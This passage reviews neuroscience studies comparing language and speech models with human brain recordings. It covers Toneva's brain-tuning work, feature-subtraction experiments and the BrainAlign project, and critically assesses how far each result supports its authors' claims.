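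Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing many models instead of altering a few. Alexander Huth had also worked on the Princeton memory study. They took 97 representations from word lists, language models, translation systems and other language software, and used each to predict fMRI recordings of five people listening to about five hours of stories. They then correlated the representations' success with three other measures.

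| What the representation is good at | Correlation with predicting brain activity |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicting the other representations | 0.864 |
| Predicting a representation from an English-to-German translation system | 0.780 |

The first row reproduces the finding that others had cited in favour of predictive coding. But by the same reasoning, the third row would imply that the brain understands English by translating it into German, and none of the five participants spoke fluent German. Based on the second row, Antonello and Huth suggest a different explanation, that word prediction is one of many ways to learn features that are useful for language in general. They acknowledge that the first two correlations are too close to show which explanation is right.

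They also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but in the small version the ninth of 12 layers predicted brain activity better, and adding the last layer did not improve the predictions anywhere in the cortex. Toneva and Wehbe had also found that, with longer contexts, the middle layers of their models predicted brain activity best. Antonello and Huth regard these results as a reason not to cite brain alignment in favour of predictive coding, but not as evidence against it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) extends the point to studies that appear to detect upcoming words in brain activity before people hear them. Neighbouring words are related, so these signals may reflect the statistics of language rather than predictions by the brain.

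Antonello and Huth therefore agree with Toneva's group that word prediction alone does not explain a high score. Aw and Toneva credit an understanding of stories, while Antonello and Huth credit features that are useful for many tasks. Both could be right, since learning to summarise novels might well produce such features. It would help to measure how general the BookSum models' representations are, which neither study did.

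### Which properties of language matter?

If models and brains share many kinds of linguistic information, then removing one kind from a model should reduce, but not eliminate, its ability to predict brain activity. Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) tested this on BERT in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, using brain recordings of 18 people listening to a story. They chose six properties of sentences, including length, tense, tree depth (the number of levels in a diagram of the sentence's grammar) and top constituents (the main phrases into which the sentence divides).

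As in Toneva's doctoral work on composed meaning, the researchers used a linear regression to subtract each property from BERT's representations. To check that this had worked, they trained a classifier to predict the property from the representations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in BERT's sixth layer before and after the subtraction. If the categories were equally common, guessing would be right about a third of the time for the first two properties and about half the time for the others.

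| Property removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Link to alignment across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 70.4 | 44.4 | 0.22 |
| Tree depth | 79.0 | 41.9 | 0.44 |
| Top constituents | 80.2 | 43.5 | 0.45 |
| Tense | 87.2 | 44.4 | 0.25 |
| Subject singular or plural | 95.0 | 55.1 | 0.25 |
| Object singular or plural | 94.5 | 54.2 | 0.26 |

Removing any one of the six properties significantly lowered brain alignment in every layer of BERT, while removing a set of random labels did not. The results for GPT-2 were similar. To investigate why alignment peaks in the middle layers, Oota and colleagues measured the correlation, across layers, between how much a removal reduced the classifier's accuracy and how much it reduced alignment over the whole brain (last column of the table). The two measures of grammatical structure had the highest correlations, so the team concludes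 that grammar contributes most to the peak. These correlations are moderate and cover only 12 layers, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all six properties matter.

Removing a property also removes anything that varies with it in the story. For example, sentences with plural subjects often had plural objects, so the experiment can't fully separate the two. Substantial alignment remained even after the researchers removed all six properties, which fits Antonello and Huth's view that models match brains because they capture many features of language at once.

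Toneva had also studied the effect of adding grammatical information to models. In a 2021 preprint, she and four colleagues trained language models to attend to grammatical and semantic structure that linguists had annotated. The models' alignment with brain activity improved significantly on one set of recordings, but the results on a second were mixed.

### Sound and meaning in speech models

Text models predict activity even in the early auditory cortex, which processes sound, although they receive no sound. Oota, Çelik and colleagues investigated this in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), using brain recordings of people reading and listening to the same *Moth Radio Hour* stories. They compared three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) with two speech models (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper). Using the same subtraction method, they removed simple features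 such as the number of letters, speech sounds and audio frequencies.

The text models' match with the early auditory cortex almost disappeared. It had come from features that text and speech share, since words with more letters usually have more sounds. The text models kept most of their alignment in the language regions. The speech models still predicted the early auditory cortex well, so they capture something about sound that the list of features misses, but their alignment in the language regions fell to chance. The table gives the size of some of these drops.

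| Feature removed | Model | Brain regions | Drop in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters | BERT | Early visual, while reading | 80–100% |
| Number of letters | BERT | Language | 0–20% |
| Pairs of adjacent speech sounds | BERT | Language | 20–40% |
| Phonological features (types of speech sound) | Wav2Vec2.0 | Language, while listening | 80–100% |

The researchers first gave the speech models about two seconds of audio at a time, which is very little for following a story, but they got the same result with up to 64 seconds. They concluded that speech models lack the kind of meaning that the brain's language regions process. They acknowledged that the text and speech models also differed in their training data and objectives, which might account for part of the gap.

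Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), who work with Nima Mesgarani at Columbia University, partly disagree in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*. *PLOS Computational Biology* published the final version in October 2026. They used electrode recordings from nine epilepsy patients who had listened to "Monkey in the Middle", one of the stories from the GPT-3 study. They predicted the signal at 1,268 electrodes from three large speech models and from six families of simpler features. Three families describe sound or the presence of speech, and the other three describe individual speech sounds, grammar and meaning. For the meaning features, GPT-4 answered 56 yes-or-no questions about each word.

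Shimizu and colleagues did not subtract features from the models. They calculated how much of the variation in brain activity the models and the features explained in common:

shared = R²(model) + R²(features) − R²(both together)

Here R² is the share of the variation that a regression explains. If the model and the features explain the same variation, combining them adds little and the shared part is large. The six families accounted for nearly all of the speech models' success in early layers and a substantial majority in later ones.

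Both studies therefore find that familiar features explain most of why speech models predict brain activity. But Shimizu and colleagues count grammar and meaning among their simple features, so their result doesn't imply that sound explains nearly everything. Shimizu and colleagues also found that speech models learn some brain-relevant meaning that lower-level features can't explain, whereas Oota and colleagues had found none. The models learn more of this meaning as they get larger and receive more context.

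Model size may explain much of the difference. Oota and colleagues, for example, used the small version of Whisper, while Shimizu and colleagues used a large one. The recordings also differ, since electrodes track changes in brain activity much faster than fMRI does. The 2023 title seems fair for the models the group tested, but too strong for speech models in general.

### Confusing program code

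Toneva has also compared people and models on program code, in a study with Sven Apel, a professor of software engineering at Saarland University. Some short patterns in code are correct but regularly mislead even experienced programmers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems' *When AI and Humans Stumble Over Program Code* (2025), the researchers used scalp-electrode recordings from an earlier study, made while people read confusing and clear versions of the same code. They compared these with a language model's perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the next piece of text harder to predict. Perplexity rose at the same places in the code as a brain signal that language researchers associate with unexpected sentence endings. Youssef Abdelsalam, a doctoral student advised by Toneva and Apel, and his colleagues then built a tool that automatically flags confusing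 code. It found more than 60% of the patterns that people had already marked, along with over 150 new ones that also coincided with increased brain activity. The correlation between perplexity and brain activity doesn't rule out that people and models stumble for different reasons, but the tool could be useful to programmers even if they do.

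## Training models on brain recordings, and Toneva's stated views, 2025 to 2026

The speech models that Oota and colleagues tested matched the brain's language regions mostly because of the sounds of words. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this by training speech models to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, a method they call brain-tuning. Schwartz and colleagues had done something similar with BERT in 2019, but Moussa and colleagues had hours of recordings per person instead of 45 minutes, and they used more controls when testing the resulting models.

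### How brain-tuning works

Moussa and colleagues started with three pretrained models of about 90 million parameters each: Wav2Vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, the half that turns sound into representations. They used 27 stories, or 6.4 hours of audio, per person from the larger Moth collection. They kept only voxels in the auditory cortex and the language regions that had a noise ceiling of at least 0.4. Most of these voxels came from the language regions, which are much larger than the auditory cortex.

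The model receives a stretch of audio and produces a series of output representations, o₁ to o_N. The researchers average these and add a linear layer, W, that turns the average into a prediction for every voxel:

ŷ = W · mean(o₁, …, o_N)

loss = ‖ŷ − y‖²

Here y is the recorded brain image. In an ordinary encoding model, researchers adjust only W. In brain-tuning they also adjust the model's transformer layers, which changes its representations. Moussa and colleagues froze only the first stage, which extracts features from the raw sound. They trained a separate model for each participant, using 24 stories for training, two to decide when to stop, and one for testing. To measure brain alignment afterwards, they fitted a new encoding model in the usual way.

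Better scores after such training could have several causes, so they also trained models on other targets.

| Training target | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain images in shuffled order | Does any brain data help? | Lower alignment and generally worse on language tasks than the original model |
| Representations from a speech model about nine times larger | Could a bigger model replace the brain? | Lower alignment, but equal or better on tasks |
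| The story audio, with Wav2Vec2.0's original training method | Does hearing the stories help? | About the same on tasks |
| Representations from the text models GPT-2 and Llama 2 | Which tasks benefit from information about meaning? | Better on two tasks |

Brain-tuning raised alignment with the language regions by about 30% in Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly in Whisper. It did not significantly raise alignment with the primary auditory regions in any of the three models. But in all three, it made alignment with the language regions depend less on simple sound features.

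The models also improved on five of six tasks, including transcribing speech and recognising that "Wake me up at eight o'clock" is a request to set an alarm. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Moussa and colleagues conclude that brain-tuning improves semantic understanding. This is less clear from the two tasks with the largest gains, which were identifying which of 39 speech sounds occur in a clip and telling apart three types of sentence that linguists designed to cover dialects and combinations of sounds. The researchers treat both tasks as partly semantic because training on text models also improved performance on them, but this evidence is indirect.

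A comparison of word pairs tests meaning more directly. In the original models, "divine" is closer to "divide", which sounds similar, than to "god", which is related in meaning. Brain-tuning narrowed this gap in the late layers of Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, so it does seem to have added some information about meaning.

Two results in the paper's appendix limit the practical benefit. Wav2Vec2.0 did slightly better on the two most improved tasks after training on Llama 2's representations than after training on brain recordings, and running a text model costs much less than scanning people. Larger models also gained less from the same amount of brain data, though more data increased the gains. A brain-tuned small HuBERT came close to the alignment of an untuned version more than three times its size, but the researchers checked this in only three participants.

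### Processing stages

In the brain, speech passes from regions that process sound to regions that process language. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) examined whether the layers of Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT follow a similar order. In the original models, the upper-middle layers predicted the language regions best, and the late layers did little better than the early ones. After brain-tuning, alignment with the language regions mostly rose from layer to layer, and the late layers predicted those regions best. The early and middle layers still predicted the primary auditory regions best.

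The training method may explain part of this result. The linear layer reads the model's final output and has to predict mainly language voxels, so training pushes the last layers most directly to match those regions. The tests on separate speech datasets are more informative, because the models never trained on those tasks. The late layers also became the best at identifying speech sounds and sentence types in these tests, while early layers stayed best at simple properties of the audio. Performance on recognising single words did not change. Moussa and Toneva suggest that the original models may already handle words well, or that simple features, such as the number of sounds, could be enough to tell the test's 35 words apart.

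### New listeners and other kinds of data

Separate models for each participant are of limited use for studying people in general, so in October 2025 Moussa and Toneva trained one model on the three Moth participants with the most data, about 16 hours each. They mapped each brain onto a common surface so that the same linear layer could serve all three. For each stretch of audio, they trained on one person's response and then on the next person's. This worked better than averaging the responses, perhaps because averaging discards information specific to one person. They trained only a small set of added weights, equal to about 0.6% of the model's parameters.

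The researchers then fitted encoding models for the five other participants. With about a fifth of the usual recordings from a new person, the brain-tuned model matched the original model's best score. Models tuned on one participant needed about twice as much data to do so. With all the recordings, the brain-tuned model's alignment was up to 50% higher than the original model's. The initial training still requires many hours of recordings. With less than six hours of stories for tuning, using three participants had no clear advantage over using one.

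The model also predicted brain activity in 16 people from another dataset, who had heard a different story, almost as well as a model tuned on those same people. This is good evidence that brain-tuning captures something general about listening to English stories. All the stories were in English, so it remains open whether the gains carry over to other languages.

Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, went further and predicted the brain responses of new listeners without any recordings from them. They trained a version of Wav2Vec2.0 on six people watching the sitcom *Friends*. For each brain region, the model splits the predicted response of person s into two parts:

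ŷ(s) = π(z)Φ + ρ(z)Δ(s)

Here z is the model's representation of the speech for that region. Φ contains 100 patterns of activity that everyone shares, and Δ(s) contains 15 that are specific to the person. The functions π and ρ set how strongly each pattern contributes at a given moment. For a new listener, the researchers use the average of the six training participants' Δ. If they have ten minutes of recordings from the listener, they adjust only Δ.

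With those ten minutes of recordings, RABBiT predicted a person's activity better than ridge regression on the same data, especially in the language regions that differ most between people. Without any recordings, it did better than TRIBEv2, a model about 80 times larger, on two datasets with 324 listeners. But TRIBEv2 also takes video, and these datasets used audio stories. The researchers also scored both models against each group's average response, so the test doesn't measure how well RABBiT predicts individual listeners.

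Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) also used *Friends* to test whether brain-tuning could improve a model's social skills. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, they trained a model that takes video and sound to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in understanding other people. The model got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even after the researchers removed all clips from *Friends*. It did not get better at judging emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. The researchers conclude that the benefit may not extend to situations unlike the training data. Few voxels in the region were reliable, and the team had to lower its reliability threshold to keep 100 to 700 per person, so the sarcasm result needs repeating with more data.

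### Is brain alignment necessary for language ability?

Brain-tuning adds information to a model. Merlin and Toneva did the reverse by training language models to predict brain activity badly. They used BERT, GPT-2 small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with the Harry Potter recordings and the reading half of the smaller Moth dataset.

Each model had two output layers, one for predicting words and one for predicting brain images. Training normally changes a whole network in the direction that reduces its errors. Merlin and Toneva let the brain-prediction layer learn in this way but reversed the direction of the change for the model beneath it. The layer kept getting better at finding brain-related information, while the model's representations changed to make that information harder to find. The total loss was

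loss = 0.1 × word-prediction loss + 10 × brain-prediction loss

The word-prediction part was meant to preserve the model's ability to handle text. A control model went through the same procedure with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the story. Any harm from the procedure itself should affect both models.

The researchers compared the two on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. For each dataset they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations and counted a win only if one model was significantly better. They also trained a brain-tuned version of each model without the reversal. The table shows the overall results.

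| Model and recordings | Control against misaligned model | Brain-tuned against original model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Control better | No significant overall gain reported |
| BERT, Moth | Control better | Brain-tuned better |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Control ahead, not significant (p = 0.055) | No significant overall gain reported |
| GPT-2, Moth | No consistent difference | Brain-tuned better |
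| Llama, Harry Potter | Control better | Brain-tuned better |
| Llama, Moth | Control better | Brain-tuned better |

With all six combinations combined, the control won significantly more often than the misaligned model. Merlin and Toneva take this to suggest that brain alignment is "necessary to maintain linguistic competence". The experiment supports a link between the two, but it doesn't show that brain alignment is necessary.

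One reason is that the comparisons included only participants for whom the training had significantly lowered brain alignment without significantly changing word prediction. For BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, six of the eight participants met both conditions. For GPT-2 and the Moth recordings, the training significantly lowered alignment for only three of six. Excluding cases where the manipulation failed is reasonable, but the results then describe only the cases where it worked. The lack of a significant difference in word prediction also doesn't prove that the two models predicted words equally well, especially since the researchers tested this only on held-out parts of the same stories.

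The averages for particular language skills are weaker than the overall result. The control won more often in all five areas, but none of these average differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some individual combinations of model and recordings did show significant differences. BERT with the Harry Potter recordings had them in all five areas, while Llama with the Moth recordings had them only in grammar and word forms. Win rates also show only how often one model beat another, not by how much.

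Another weakness of the control is that shuffled brain images have little to do with the text, so the control model had little real information to remove. The misaligned model had to remove text-related information, and losing almost any such information might harm its language skills. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of text-related information that does not predict brain activity. If the misaligned model still did worse, the evidence that brain alignment itself affects language skills would be much stronger.

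The brain-tuned models provide some independent support. They beat the control in all six combinations, but the control had been through adversarial training, so the original model is the fairer comparison. The brain-tuned models were significantly better overall than the original in four of the six. Merlin and Toneva acknowledge that the original models remained stronger in some settings. All three models are also very small by 2026 standards, and in the earlier speech experiments the gains from brain-tuning shrank as models got larger. The results better fit Merlin and Toneva's more modest conclusion, which is that they have initial evidence that brain alignment is "functionally important".

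### The BrainAlign project

Toneva's European Research Council grant is meant to extend this work. It funds a project called BrainAlign, which will receive nearly €1.5 million over five years, according to MPI-SWS's *News 2025* (2025). Fewer than 13% of that year's applicants for this type of grant succeeded. The project aims to build language models whose internal processing reflects brain recordings of people reading and listening to large amounts of everyday language. It focuses on understanding long stretches of text, and will also use the models to study the brain.

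MPI-SWS presents the project as an alternative to making models ever larger, which it says would take unrealistic amounts of data, computing power and energy. The experiments so far don't show that training on brain recordings can replace making models larger. They used small models, and brain data are scarce and expensive to collect.

MPI-SWS's *NeuroAI position*, a job advertisement for the September 2026 application round, describes a planned team of three postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students working with Toneva. The successful candidate will develop ways to combine fMRI data from different experiments and participants. Such data are difficult to combine. When Moussa and Toneva added the Moth recordings to the *Friends* data for RABBiT, predictions did not consistently improve. The advertisement and Toneva's profile on The Transmitter both name her as head of the BrAIN group.

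### Language models as model organisms

Toneva (2026) explains the reasoning behind this research for a wider audience in her 22 June essay, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. She argues that a single "brain score", a summary of how well a model predicts brain activity, can mislead researchers. She cites her group's earlier finding that text models predict activity in the auditory cortex through word length. She writes that her group noticed the problem only because scientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. A similar coincidence could go unnoticed in less familiar regions.

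She therefore distinguishes language models from traditional computational models of the brain. In a traditional model, researchers build in a mechanism they think matters and test whether it explains their observations. Nobody designed a language model's mechanisms to test a theory about the brain, and researchers often don't know what those mechanisms are. Toneva compares language models with mice and fruit flies, which biologists also have to investigate before they can use them to learn about people. She proposes finding a mechanism inside the model, altering it, and checking whether the model still predicts brain activity. If the model resembles the brain too little to be useful, researchers can brain-tune it first.

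This seems a better use of language models than ranking them by brain score, but the comparison with animals has a limit. Mice and people inherited many of their mechanisms from common ancestors, so biologists have some reason to expect a finding in one to hold in the other. Language models don't share that ancestry, so researchers have to check each mechanism against the brain separately. Brain-tuning complicates the check, because training a model on brain recordings improves its predictions of similar recordings whether or not it works as the brain does.

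Toneva is also more optimistic than the experiments justify when she suggests that researchers could study brain-tuned models to form new hypotheses about the auditory cortex. In the 2024 experiments, alignment with the primary auditory regions did not significantly improve, and in the October 2025 study, alignment with the auditory cortex fell slightly. Moussa and Toneva attribute the fall partly to their choice of later layers, and think the larger language regions may also have dominated the training. The language regions are a more promising source of new hypotheses.

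The essay describes two main obstacles. AI models and brains have different structures, and researchers are still working out how to map one onto the other. Tuning a large model also takes more brain data than a single study usually provides. Toneva says her group is trying to reduce the amount needed by combining data across participants, but that "there is still a long road ahead".

Her proposal also depends on better tools for finding out how a model works. Sun and Toneva (2026) address part of this problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* with an algorithm that estimates whether two networks solve a task in the same way, without first having to describe how either one does it. Researchers would like to answer the same question about a model and a brain, but Sun and Toneva tested their algorithm on transformers, whose internal workings can be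 fully measured.

### What Toneva has said about safety

The clearest reference to AI safety in this work is in the misalignment paper, where Merlin and Toneva mention the idea that brain-aligned models may be safer and more trustworthy. They give it as one reason for interest in brain alignment but don't argue for it themselves. They attribute the idea to Patrick Mineault and colleagues, who argue in *NeuroAI for AI safety* (2024) that researchers should try out safety mechanisms inspired by neuroscience before more advanced AI systems arrive.

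Toneva says nothing about AI risk, regulation or governance in the Transmitter essay, which is about how to study the brain, or in her comments to ELLIS about the BrainAlign grant. According to her web page, in November 2022 she joined an ELLIS unit that focuses on safe, trustworthy and explainable machine learning, but membership doesn't show how dangerous she thinks AI is or what she thinks governments should do about it.
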